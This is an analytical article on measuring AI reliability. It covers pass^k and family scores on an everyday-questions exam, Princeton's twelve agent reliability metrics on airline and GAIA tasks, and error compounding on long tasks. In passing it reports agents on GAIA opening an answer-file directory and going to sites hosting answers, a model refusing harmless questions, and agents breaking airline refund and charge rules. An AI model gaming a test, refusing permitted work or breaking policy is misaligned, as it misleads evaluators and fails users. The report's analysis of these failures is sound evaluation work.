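$$\text{family pass@}k(f) = 1-\prod_{j=1}^{4}\bigl(1-\text{pass@}k(f,j)\bigr) \qquad\quad \text{family pass}^{\wedge}k(f) = \prod_{j=1}^{4}\text{pass}^{\wedge}k(f,j)$$

With $k = 4$, family pass@4 is the chance that at least one of the 16 runs succeeds, and family pass^4 is the chance that all of them do. The benchmark score for each metric is its average over the 136 families, and the "Family Reliability Gap" is the average family pass@4 minus the average family pass^4. The next table applies the formulas to made-up results for the neon-sign family.

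| Correct answers out of six on the four questions | Pass@1 | Family pass@4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6, 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6, 6, 6, 5 | 95.8% | 100% | 33.3% |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 83.3% | 100% | 1.2% |
| 6, 6, 6, 0 | 75.0% | 100% | 0% |
| 3, 0, 0, 0 | 12.5% | 100% | 0% |

Family pass^4 is very strict, since one mistake in 24 runs lowers the family's score by two-thirds. Family pass@4 is extremely lenient, and a model can get a perfect score without being able to answer every question. In the last row, the model scores 100% even though it never answers three of the questions correctly and gets the fourth right only half the time.

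### What the 18 models scored

The top five models had a pass@1 of 96% to 98% and a family pass@4 of 100%, but their family pass^4 averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family pass^4, at 92.4%. The Family Reliability Gap ranged from 7.6 points for GPT-6.2 Astra to 80.1 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small, fast model. The table gives results for the top five and three others at their highest tested reasoning effort. The last column shows the reliability gap on single questions (pass@4 minus pass^4).

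| Model | Pass@1 | Family pass^4 | Pass@4 | Pass^4 | Single-question gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 0.4 points |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 2.6 points |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 2.3 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 3.1 points |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 3.2 points |
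| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 3.8 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 6.4 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 31.0 points |

Small differences in pass@1 become large ones in family pass^4. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on pass@1 and by 29.4 points on family pass^4. But with only 136 families, the margins of error on family pass^4 are about ±4 to 6 points for the top five models, so the order of neighboring models is uncertain.

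### Inconsistency or a missing skill

On average across the models, Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall in family pass^4 to questions that a model fails every time and half to occasional lapses.

GPT-6.2 Astra's split is very different. Its gap on single questions is only 0.4 points, so when it fails a question, it nearly always fails it on every run. Judging from its pass@4, it fails about 11 of the 544 questions almost every time, and those questions explain nearly all of its 7.6-point family gap. It closely resembles agent A, which always solves the same tasks and always fails the others. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is much more like agent B, because it answers many of the questions it fails correctly on other runs.

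Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail elementary tasks for lack of capability, because family pass@4 is nearly 100%. That measure alone is too lenient to support the conclusion, but they have better evidence. A model that lacked a whole skill, such as counting objects, would tend to fail several questions in the same family, but failing one question only weakly predicts failing the others. Gemini 4 Carbon's pass^4 on single questions is 93.8%, so if failures were unrelated, its family score would be 0.938⁴, or 77.4%. The measured score is only slightly higher, at 80.5%. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failed run had failures on exactly one question.

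This is good evidence that the models have the general skills, but a comparison across models suggests that many of the remaining failures are not random lapses. In 83 of the 122 families where at least two models failed, a single question accounted for at least half of the failed runs. In the most extreme example Kelly and colleagues give, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question in a spatial-reasoning family. That question produced 78 failures in 108 runs, while the other three questions together produced 11.

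Random lapses would not cluster on one question like this. Something about the variant makes it harder for models from several companies, even though its writers tried to keep the difficulty constant. It passed the manual audit, so an obvious error in the answer key is unlikely. But the human testers attempted only the seed questions, so no one has measured whether people find the variant as easy as its seed.

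A few faulty questions could also substantially affect the highest scores. Claude Fable 5.2 audited the answers that the grader had marked wrong and flagged 3% of them, or about 0.3% of all runs, as possibly correct. But a single wrong answer key would make an otherwise perfect model fail a whole family and lower its score by 0.7 points, and GPT-6.2 Astra is only about ten families short of a perfect score.

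### What the models got wrong

Visual perception errors account for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common is misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture (31% of wrong answers), followed by miscounting objects (23%). The share is high partly because 58% of the questions include pictures, but the models also do worse on these questions. The top nine models scored 83% to 97% on family pass^4 for text-only families and 64% to 89% for families with pictures.

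In 40% of the cases where a model failed a question, its answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. In 16%, the error involved an object that was partly hidden or overlapped another, such as a key in a bunch. In 8% of wrong answers, the model either accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed the detail the question's writers had changed. The puzzle errors resemble the memorization that Mirzadeh and colleagues tested for two years earlier.

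The smallest models also made mistakes in simple text procedures, such as editing a string step by step. In 42 of 132 such cases, the model showed it had the skill by working out the correct result, but then wrote a different final answer.

These percentages are approximate. Claude Fable 5.2 assigned the causes after reading one failed answer for each combination of model and question, and it was also one of the models tested. Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the task and chose the same cause 84% of the time.

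A small number of failures were refusals or other missing answers. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of its runs, and its family pass^4 would rise from 63.0% to 67.4% if refusals and other missing answers counted as correct. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures because the questions are harmless. That is reasonable for measuring what users will experience, though a refusal is easier for them to notice than a wrong count.

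### What extra reasoning changed

Many models have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much they reason before answering. Kelly and colleagues compared low and high settings on the same questions.

| Model | Pass@4, low → highest effort | Pass^4, low → highest effort | Family pass^4, low → highest effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.9% → 97.9% | 90.7% → 97.5% | 74.3% → 92.4% |
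| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% → 97.0% | 84.4% → 93.8% | 63.1% → 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 86.4% → 94.5% | 71.4% → 89.2% | 35.3% → 67.6% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 97.6% → 97.9% | 96.0% → 95.6% | 86.8% → 85.8% |

More reasoning removed almost all of GPT-6.2 Astra's inconsistency but did not help it answer the questions it couldn't answer at low effort. This is as clear a floor gain as one could expect in real data. Gemini 4 Neon gained nothing from the highest setting, although it used about 12 times as many reasoning tokens.

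On single questions, extra reasoning effort raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's pass@4 by 8 points, so it raised the model's ceiling on these questions as well as its floor. Kelly and colleagues conclude that effort mainly raises the floor, since family pass@4 stays near 100% at both effort settings, but a score that starts near 100% has little room to rise.

The benefit of higher effort depends heavily on the type of question. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, its family pass^4 rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on math and symbol-manipulation questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision questions. A likely reason is that written working lets a model check each step of a calculation, but it helps little if the model has misread the picture.

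Gemini 3.6 Flash, a cheaper model, had a family pass^4 of 44.7% at high reasoning effort, 36.6% at low effort and only 8.0% with reasoning turned off. A company that turns reasoning off to save money could therefore lose most of the reliability it expected from the published score.

### How people did on the same questions

The human testers worked alone with pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, without calculators, web search or AI. They got 80.3% of the 315 candidate seeds right, with a median time of 1.5 minutes, and 90.8% of the 136 seeds that remained after filtering. So "easy for people" doesn't mean that a person reliably gets these questions right on the first try, and the 12 highest-ranked models all have a pass@1 above 90.8% on the full benchmark. The 90.8% is also inflated, because the team had already removed the seeds that people found hardest.

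No one measured family pass^4 for people. If a person had a 90.8% chance of success on each of 16 independent attempts, the chance of 16 successes would be about 21%, well below the leading models' scores. This is probably too pessimistic, since someone who has correctly counted the mugs in a picture will usually count them correctly again. Still, Kelly and colleagues have shown only that most people can solve the seeds, not that they meet the exam's standard for models.

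People and models also struggle with different kinds of questions. On the candidate seeds, people did best on vision (84%) and worst on math and symbol manipulation (76%). On the final seeds, the 18 models were most accurate on math and symbol manipulation (98% on average) and least accurate on vision (83%). Some human errors were lapses of attention, such as leaving out a letter when listing the capitals in a sentence. More surprisingly, three of four testers named a real treaty when asked about an event that had never happened.

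The size of the Family Reliability Gap doesn't seem to depend on the questions that some testers missed. When Kelly and colleagues kept only the 86 families whose seed question all four testers had solved, the gap ranged from 7.0 to 80.6 points, almost the same as before.

### Questions selected because models failed them

The main limitation of the scores is that the team excluded easy questions that the panel always answered correctly. If all five models on the original panel had a 97% success rate on a question, the chance of at least one failure in 20 runs would be 46%. With a 99.9% success rate, it would be only 2%. The filter therefore favors questions with higher failure rates, so a model that fails 2% of the exam will probably fail a smaller share of ordinary easy questions. Estimating how much smaller would require knowing how many candidate questions the panel always answered correctly.

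Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that they chose questions to expose blind spots and that the exam is not a fair sample of everyday requests. They point out that 16 of the 18 models came out after they finished collecting the questions. None of the 18 was on the panel, so the panel filter didn't pick questions because these models had failed them. The exam is still useful for comparing models on known weak points and checking whether a new model has overcome them.

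The filter may still have biased comparisons between companies. Six of the seven panel models came from Google or Anthropic and only one from OpenAI. If new models tend to fail the same kinds of questions as their predecessors, the exam will be harder for Google's and Anthropic's models than for OpenAI's, which could account for some of OpenAI's lead. The exam could also have favored Google, because a Gemini model graded the answers and Gemini generated most of the pictures. Kelly and colleagues note that non-Google models got the highest scores on questions with pictures, so any advantage for Gemini can't be very large.

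Tests of the ceiling have the same selection problem. According to the University of Sydney's *ai is failing humanitys last exam* (2026), the organizers of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of graduate-level questions, rejected every question that a leading model could answer at the time. GPT-4o scored 2.7% when the benchmark came out in early 2025. The score was low partly because the subjects were difficult and partly because the organizers had removed the questions that models could already answer.

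Future versions of Humanity's First Exam will probably have the same bias. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes a public contest, open until December 15, for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. New questions of this kind will keep the exam difficult as models improve. They will also make the floor harder to track, because a model could become more reliable at everyday work and still score lower on the next version.

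## Testing whether agents repeat their successes

Before each new run of an agent test, testers have to restore everything the agent could have changed. If an agent cancels a booking, for example, it changes the airline's database, and a second run that started from the changed database would be a different task. Tests that only ask a model questions can be repeated without this step because answering doesn't change anything.

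### How a repeated agent test works

τ-bench, which introduced pass^k in 2024, is a good model of such a test. The agent works for an airline or an online shop. It has tools for looking up and changing records, and a written policy on matters such as refunds. A second language model plays the customer, who might want an earlier flight. Each run has the same steps:

1. The software restores the database to its starting state.
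2. The simulated customer makes a request. The agent asks questions, looks up records and makes changes until the conversation ends.
3. The grader compares the final database with the one a correct solution would have produced.

Grading the final state lets the agent take any route to the right result. For example, it may check the fare and the seats in a different order from one run to the next.

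The evaluator can then repeat the task under altered conditions. In a rewording test, the customer asks for the same thing in different words. An interface test changes how the data and tools look, such as by giving a departure time as 2:00 PM instead of 14:00. In fault injection, the test software makes some tool calls fail. The correct final state stays the same in all three, so if the success rate falls by more than the run-to-run noise, the agent is sensitive to the change.

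GPT-4o's pass^8 of about 25% in 2024 came from the retail tasks. Rabanser and colleagues report that another group found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. According to Princeton's page on the airline benchmark, some answer keys listed the wrong passenger details or required cancellations that the airline's policy forbids, and some tasks involved flights on dates that had already passed. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 52.8% on all 50 tasks and 71.8% on the 26 without those errors. Several models released in 2026 score about 80% on those 26.

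### Princeton's twelve metrics

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton designed the broadest of these tests. They based its four dimensions on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power judge whether a system is dependable. The test has twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether the runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
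| | Action mix | Whether runs use the same kinds of action in the same proportions |
| | Action order | Whether runs take their actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How little the cost, time and number of calls vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Share of normal accuracy kept when tool calls fail |
| | Environment | Share kept when data formats and tool interfaces change |
| | Prompt | Share kept when the request is in different words |
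| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | How often a success gets a higher confidence rating than a failure |
| | Brier score | How close each confidence rating was to the result |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of runs in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm | How mild the breaches were |

The outcome metric in the final version of the paper is the average over tasks of $(2\hat p-1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the observed success rate on a task. For action order, the evaluators count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's list of actions into another's, divide by the length of the longer list, and subtract the result from 1. If two runs take the same four actions but with the middle two swapped, they score 0.5 for order and 1 for action mix.

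The three robustness metrics and the Brier score are

$$R=\min\!\left(\frac{\text{accuracy under changed conditions}}{\text{normal accuracy}},\,1\right) \qquad\quad P=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

where $c_i$ is the agent's stated confidence from 0 to 1, and $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score, and leaves safety out.

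The final version covers 15 models, from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026). Each attempted the 26 airline tasks and GAIA, a set of 165 questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, reading files and running code. The published protocol is five runs per task, at temperature zero except for reasoning models, which don't let the operator set it. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that temperature zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be in ordinary use.

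### Accuracy rose faster than the reliability score

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website that hosts the final results, concludes that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of development, while reliability improved only slightly. The next table shows five of the models, with data from the tracker's pages on GPT-5.5, Google's models, Claude 3 Haiku and GAIA.

| Model | Released | GAIA accuracy | GAIA reliability | Airline accuracy | Airline reliability |
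|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 12.9% | 0.69 | 20.5% | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 52.5% | 0.78 | 71.8% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 76.2% | 0.82 | 82.1% | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 62.8% | 0.79 | 79.5% | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 79.2% | 0.84 | 80.8% | 0.86 |

Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy on GAIA rose by 24 points and reliability by only 0.04. The small rise in reliability combines gains and losses. The newer model got the same result more often, raising outcome consistency from 0.73 to 0.83. But its actions varied more, with the score for action order falling from 0.71 to 0.61 and the score for action mix from 0.87 to 0.81.

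Varied routes are a problem for a company that has to audit each step its agent takes, but they matter much less to someone who wants a correct answer to a research question. Rabanser and colleagues make this point and suggest leaving those two metrics out of the overall score where flexibility is useful.

The agents vary more in the order of their actions than in their choice of actions. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scores 0.71 for action mix and 0.53 for order. Its resource score is 0.61, which means the standard deviation of its time, cost and number of calls on a task was about half the average. A company could budget for the agent's average use but would often be wrong about a single task. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models' costs became less predictable on harder questions, where newer Claude models in particular took many more actions.

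According to the tracker, smaller models are also often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to solve a task. Gemini 3.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro make a fair comparison because their accuracy is similar. Flash has higher outcome consistency on the airline tasks (0.86 to 0.79), and the two are nearly equal on GAIA (0.84 to 0.83). But the airline difference comes from two tasks, and the metric has a problem when used to compare models of very different ability.

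### Why an agent that always fails looks consistent

The formula $(2p-1)^2$ gives a perfect score to an agent that always fails and 0 to one that succeeds half the time. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.5 Flash have the same outcome consistency, 0.84, although one gets 12.9% of the questions right and the other 79.2%. Since $p^2 = p - \frac{1-(2p-1)^2}{4}$, we can estimate pass^2 from the published accuracy and consistency. The two models' floors are far apart, with pass^2 under 10% for Claude 3 Haiku and over 70% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

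Learning something new can therefore lower the score. If an agent goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its score on that task drops from 1 to 0. Agent A from earlier had a perfect score when it always solved 70 tasks and never solved the other 30. After the upgrade that let it solve those 30 about 20% of the time, its score would fall to 0.81, even though it would still solve the first 70 every time and its users would be no worse off.

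The metric also compares only passes and failures, so it doesn't capture some of the inconsistency that users notice. For example, a New York City chatbot gave ten journalists different wrong answers to the same question. The formula would have given it a perfect 1 because all ten answers were failures, although Rabanser and colleagues argue that low outcome consistency would have exposed the problem.

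Small numbers of runs push the score up as well. For $K$ runs, its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(2\hat p-1)^2\right]=(2p-1)^2+\frac{4p(1-p)}{K}$$

An agent with a true success rate of 50% should score 0, but it scores 0.2 on average with five runs and 0.33 with three.

The discussion above concerns the corrected formula. The February 2026 preprint used a worse one, which divided the sample variance of the runs by $\hat p(1-\hat p)$. For five pass-or-fail results, this ratio is always 1.25 unless all the runs agree. Subtracting it from 1 gives −0.25, which the software rounded up to zero. Four successes in five therefore scored zero, as did three in five, and the average score was the share of tasks on which all the runs agreed. The preprint's announcement, *New Paper*, gave outcome consistency as 30% to 75%. Four readers independently pointed out the mistake.

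Princeton attributes the mistake to the formula for sample variance, which inflates the spread by a factor of $K/(K-1)$. That can't be the whole explanation, because without the factor the ratio would be exactly 1 and every task with mixed results would still get zero. The new formula works because it also changes the denominator to ¼, the variance of a fifty-fifty result. The old denominator was meant to keep consistency separate from capability, and losing that separation is why a weak agent can score so high. Corrected scores, averaged over the two benchmarks, range from 0.55 to 0.87.

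### Whether newer agents repeat more of their successes

The airline results are detailed enough to answer this more directly. They seem to come from three runs per task, although the protocol specifies five. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 runs, which is three runs of each of the 26 tasks. Five runs of each would make 130, and no whole number of successes in 130 gives 79.5%. With three runs, a task adds 1 to the consistency total if all the runs agree and 1/9 if they don't. GPT-5.5's consistency score of 0.829 therefore means its runs agreed on 21 of the 26 tasks, and GPT-5.2's score of 0.795 means its runs agreed on 20. Combining these counts with accuracy shows, to within a few tasks, how many tasks each model solved at least once and how many it solved every time.

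| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Solved at least once, of 26 | Solved all three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.76 | 8–10 | 1–3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 0.66 | 22–25 | 12–15 |
| GPT-5.2 (without extended reasoning) | 60.3% | 0.79 | 18–19 | 12–13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 0.79 | 24–25 | 18–19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 23–24 | 18–19 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 0.86 | 23 | 19 |

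GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 have nearly the same outcome consistency, because GPT-5.2 had mixed results on six tasks and GPT-5.5 on five. But GPT-5.5 solved about six more tasks three times out of three, which raises pass^3 from just under 50% to about 70%. Of the tasks each model solved at least once, GPT-5.2 solved about two-thirds on all three runs, and GPT-5.5 solved nearly four-fifths. Google's models improved similarly. With only 26 tasks, a difference of one or two isn't meaningful, but the difference of six between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 is harder to attribute to luck.

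Results on GAIA are more mixed. Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimated pass^2 is about 70%, up from a little over 40% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5's outcome consistency is only 0.60, one of the lowest of the 15. According to the tracker, neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 is more reliable on GAIA than its predecessor.

The final version also fixed flaws in the GAIA test itself. Agents could open a directory that held the answer file, and the paths of attached files revealed the benchmark's name. Many agents went straight to websites that host the answers. Every task with an Excel spreadsheet had also failed because a software component was missing. Leaked answers would raise both accuracy and consistency, while the spreadsheet fault lowered accuracy but made agents look more consistent, because they failed those tasks every time. It is hard to say which effect was larger, so GAIA scores from before and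 after the repairs aren't comparable.

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton say their general conclusion survived the new models and the corrections. That is true of the overall score, which still rises much more slowly than accuracy. However, "small gains" is misleading as a description of the floor, because pass^3 rose substantially on the airline tasks. The researchers would answer that pass^k rises with accuracy and that they wanted to measure what accuracy leaves out. That is a fair point, and the share of airline tasks with mixed results has changed little. But a customer who makes the same request three times benefits from a higher pass^3, whatever the cause.

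### Better calibration without better self-knowledge

After each task, the evaluators asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. On the airline tasks, calibration was 0.33 for Claude 3 Haiku, 0.73 for GPT-5.2 and 0.89 for GPT-5.5. According to the tracker, better calibration is one of the clear improvements in recent models.

These three scores don't show that the newer models estimate their own accuracy better. Rabanser and colleagues found that all the agents were severely overconfident on the airline tasks. If an agent is overconfident at every confidence level, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, the three models' average confidence was about 88%, 88% and 91%, so confidence barely changed while accuracy rose.

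The Brier score has the same property. An agent that always states 90% confidence would score 0.35 with an accuracy of 20% and 0.83 with an accuracy of 80%. Since the Brier score makes up a third of the overall reliability score, part of the already modest gain in reliability comes from higher accuracy.

The GAIA results are better evidence of real progress. The most reliable agent on that benchmark has a calibration of 0.97 and an accuracy of 68.5%, so its average confidence must be within about three points of its success rate. Always reporting 90% confidence would not have produced that calibration score.

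A user deciding which results to check needs discrimination more than calibration. A discrimination score of 0.5 means that the model's confidence separates successes from failures no better than a coin toss. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.77 on GAIA, while its successor, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored only 0.57, although the newer model is far more accurate. GPT-5.5 scored 0.76 on GAIA and 0.72 on the airline tasks.

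Safety improved more clearly, with the share of airline runs that broke at least one rule falling from 64% for Claude 3 Haiku to 6% for GPT-5.5. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach. When GPT-5.5 broke a rule, the average severity was 0.6, on a scale where a medium breach counts as 0.5 and a high one as 1. That average comes from about five runs, and GPT-4o, which judged the breaches, may have gotten some wrong.

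### Rewording, new interfaces and injected faults

Rewording the requests separated the models more than the other changes did. GPT-4o rewrote each request five times in the style of a hurried person typing, with abbreviations, typos and sentence fragments. On GAIA, the 15 agents kept between 66% and 100% of their normal accuracy, and the agent with the highest overall reliability kept only 77%. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 kept 87% and GPT-5.5 kept 100%.

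Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks differ because an airline agent has few valid moves, so a slight misreading does little damage. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different web search and get further off course with every step.

Some of the loss may have come from the rewording. Every version is supposed to keep the exact meaning, but some of the paper's examples don't. One original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version mentions France and Paris, which gives away the first two steps. In an example from a stronger set of rewordings, which the main results don't use, a customer with three checked bags becomes a customer with three bags, so an agent that didn't add checked baggage would have done nothing wrong.

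For the interface test, the Princeton researchers renamed data fields, changed date and time formats, and wrapped the tools' responses in an extra layer. Most agents kept nearly all their accuracy. GPT-5.5 kept 92% on the airline tasks, which is equivalent to 57 successes instead of 62 and could easily be chance. The score for accuracy kept can't exceed 1, so chance alone will push an unaffected agent's average slightly below 1. Raj and colleagues saw one agent's success rate fall to 0.1% when it had to write XML instead of JSON. The Princeton researchers made milder changes and note that they left out disruptions such as a new version of a company's database.

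The fault test exposed agents to far fewer errors than its 20% fault rate suggests. Each call had a 20% chance of a fault, most often a timeout, a server error or a rate limit. In the published pseudocode, the test software retries the call before the agent sees the fault, although the paper describes the agent as retrying. The software makes up to three attempts, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three fail 10.5% of the time, so only about 2% of calls reach the agent as errors. An agent that made ten calls would have a 19% chance of meeting at least one error, compared with 89% if every fault got through.

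On GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy under these faults, and the other kept 62%. The tracker's conclusion is that agents handle genuine technical failures gracefully. If the software followed the pseudocode, most runs could have contained at most a few such failures, so the conclusion has little support.

### Other ways to design the test

Princeton's tests change one condition at a time, but a real customer may type carelessly while the booking system is slow. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) treats reliability as a surface over three variables: the number of repeats, how far the task departs from its original form, and how severe the faults are. This can show whether an agent that handles each difficulty alone fails when they occur together. The idea of introducing faults comes from chaos engineering, in which engineers deliberately break parts of a system to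 see whether the rest keeps working.

Other benchmarks differ mainly in how many times they repeat a task. Claw-Eval uses three runs per task, while Milletarì and Kundu used up to 40 on Thinkingbox. An agent with a 90% success rate on a task would pass three runs in a row 73% of the time, so it would usually look dependable on that task in a three-run test. It would pass 40 in a row only 1.5% of the time. But repeating each of Thinkingbox's roughly 500 tasks 40 times takes about 20,000 runs, compared with 78 for each model's normal score on Princeton's airline tasks.

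## Measuring reliability on long tasks

An agent's success rate on short tasks can be a poor guide to its success rate on long ones, because a long task gives it more chances to go wrong. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and one wrong step ruins it. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, regardless of what came before, the agent completes the task in about 37% of runs, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. At 99.9% per step, it completes the task in about 90% of runs.

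### How small error rates add up

If each step succeeds with probability $a$, a task of $N$ steps succeeds with probability $a^N$. The length $N_s$ at which the agent succeeds with probability $s$ is therefore

$$N_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln a} \approx \frac{-\ln s}{1-a}$$

The approximation is accurate when $a$ is close to 1. It implies that halving the error rate per step doubles the length of task the agent can handle.

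| Success rate per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps completed 50% of the time | Steps completed 80% of the time | Steps completed 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 | 2 | fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

An agent whose success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.9% makes fewer mistakes on steps it could already do, which is a floor gain. But on a task of 693 steps, its success rate rises from about 0.1% to 50%. Given ten runs, its chance of at least one success rises from 1% to 99.9%, so a floor gain per step can produce a much higher ceiling on a benchmark made of such tasks.

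Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that a rise from 99% to 99.9% on a benchmark of single steps looks like stagnation, even though the agent can now handle tasks ten times as long. To study long tasks directly, they gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. At each turn, the model had to look up some words and add their numbers to a running total. The work needed no planning or outside knowledge, so a wrong total meant the model had made a mistake in carrying out the instructions. Larger models kept the total right for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on the first turn.

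### When one step affects the next

The simple formula assumes a constant error rate, but Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy per step fell as a run went on. To find out why, they inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes the record contained, the more likely the model was to make another. Larger models had the same weakness, while models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it. A model with this weakness does worse on long tasks than its accuracy on the first few steps would predict.

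Error recovery, by contrast, lets an agent complete longer tasks. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine in ten of them, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage. It then has a 50% chance of completing about 693 steps instead of 69, just as if it made one-tenth as many mistakes. Running a test after every edit to a program can help an agent recover in this way, if the test detects the mistake and the agent knows how to fix it.

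Differences between tasks also slow the decline in the average success rate. Suppose the error rate per step is 0.1% on half the tasks and 1.9% on the other half, so that it averages 1%. Over 500 steps, the agent succeeds on 61% of the easier tasks and almost none of the harder ones, for an average of 30%. The simple formula with a 1% error rate gives 0.7%.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested models on three artificial task families at increasing numbers of steps. Success fell slowly on refchain, faster on ledger and fastest on cipher, and this order held for most models. According to the study, an agent that seems reliable at 8 steps may fail almost every time at 32. If the error rate per step were constant, testers could predict this drop, because the 32-step success rate would be the fourth power of the 8-step rate. They can't assume that it is constant, so they need to test several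 lengths.

### Ten models on tasks of four lengths

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested models on more realistic work. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them by how long a person would need. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times with each of two scaffolds, and 23,392 runs were completed. The table shows pass@1 with the standard scaffold for five of the models and the average for all ten.

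| Model | Up to 5 minutes | 5–30 minutes | 30–120 minutes | Over 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 89.9% | 78.8% | 66.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 96.0% | 78.8% | 79.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 84.8% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 47.5% | 22.2% | 34.3% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 12.1% | 12.1% | 8.1% |
| Average of all ten | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |

Every model did worse on the longest tasks than on the shortest. GLM-4.5 Air scored highest on the shortest tasks but scored 13 points below Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3 on the longest.

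The decline depended heavily on the type of work. Khanal and colleagues gave partial credit for completed parts of a task, and the average score on software tasks fell from 0.90 for the shortest to 0.44 for the longest. On document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task of that length needs 15 to 25. The time a task takes a person is therefore an unreliable measure of how many chances an agent has to fail.

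Khanal and colleagues also argue that success fell faster than a constant error rate would predict. They treat a 30-to-120-minute task as equivalent to four short ones in a row, so Qwen3 30B, which scored 75.8% on short tasks, should score 0.758⁴, or 33%, on these longer ones. It scored 22.2%. But by the same calculation, eight of the ten models did better than predicted in that range. In the 5-to-30-minute range, where they assume a task is equivalent to two short ones, six of the ten did worse. The multiples of two and four are also hard to justify, since a 60-minute task is at least 12 times as long as any task in the shortest group.

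They attribute this to errors coming in clusters, because a confused agent tends to stay confused. But clustering alone wouldn't make success fall faster than the formula predicts. If the first wrong step ruins a task, later errors do no further harm, and for the same average accuracy per step, clustering would leave more runs free of errors. The faster fall occurs when accuracy worsens during a run, as Sinha and colleagues observed, or when a confused agent loses the ability to repair its mistakes.

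The test's limits may have caused some failures too. The software stopped a run when it had used 120,000 input tokens or when the agent repeated the same action three times within six steps. These rules stop agents that are stuck, but the token limit could also end a long run that was going well.

Khanal and colleagues tried to help the agents by giving them a notebook for important observations. On long tasks, the notebook lowered the partial-credit score or left it about the same for all ten models. In a smaller trial, they had suspected that writing and rereading notes took strong models more steps than it saved.

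They also report that the four strongest models' results varied about 2.4 to 2.6 times as much on longer tasks as on shorter ones, and they call this increase a signature of capability. Most of the increase follows from the drop in the average success rate. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate, and it more than doubles when $p$ falls from 93% to 83%.

### How METR measures a time horizon

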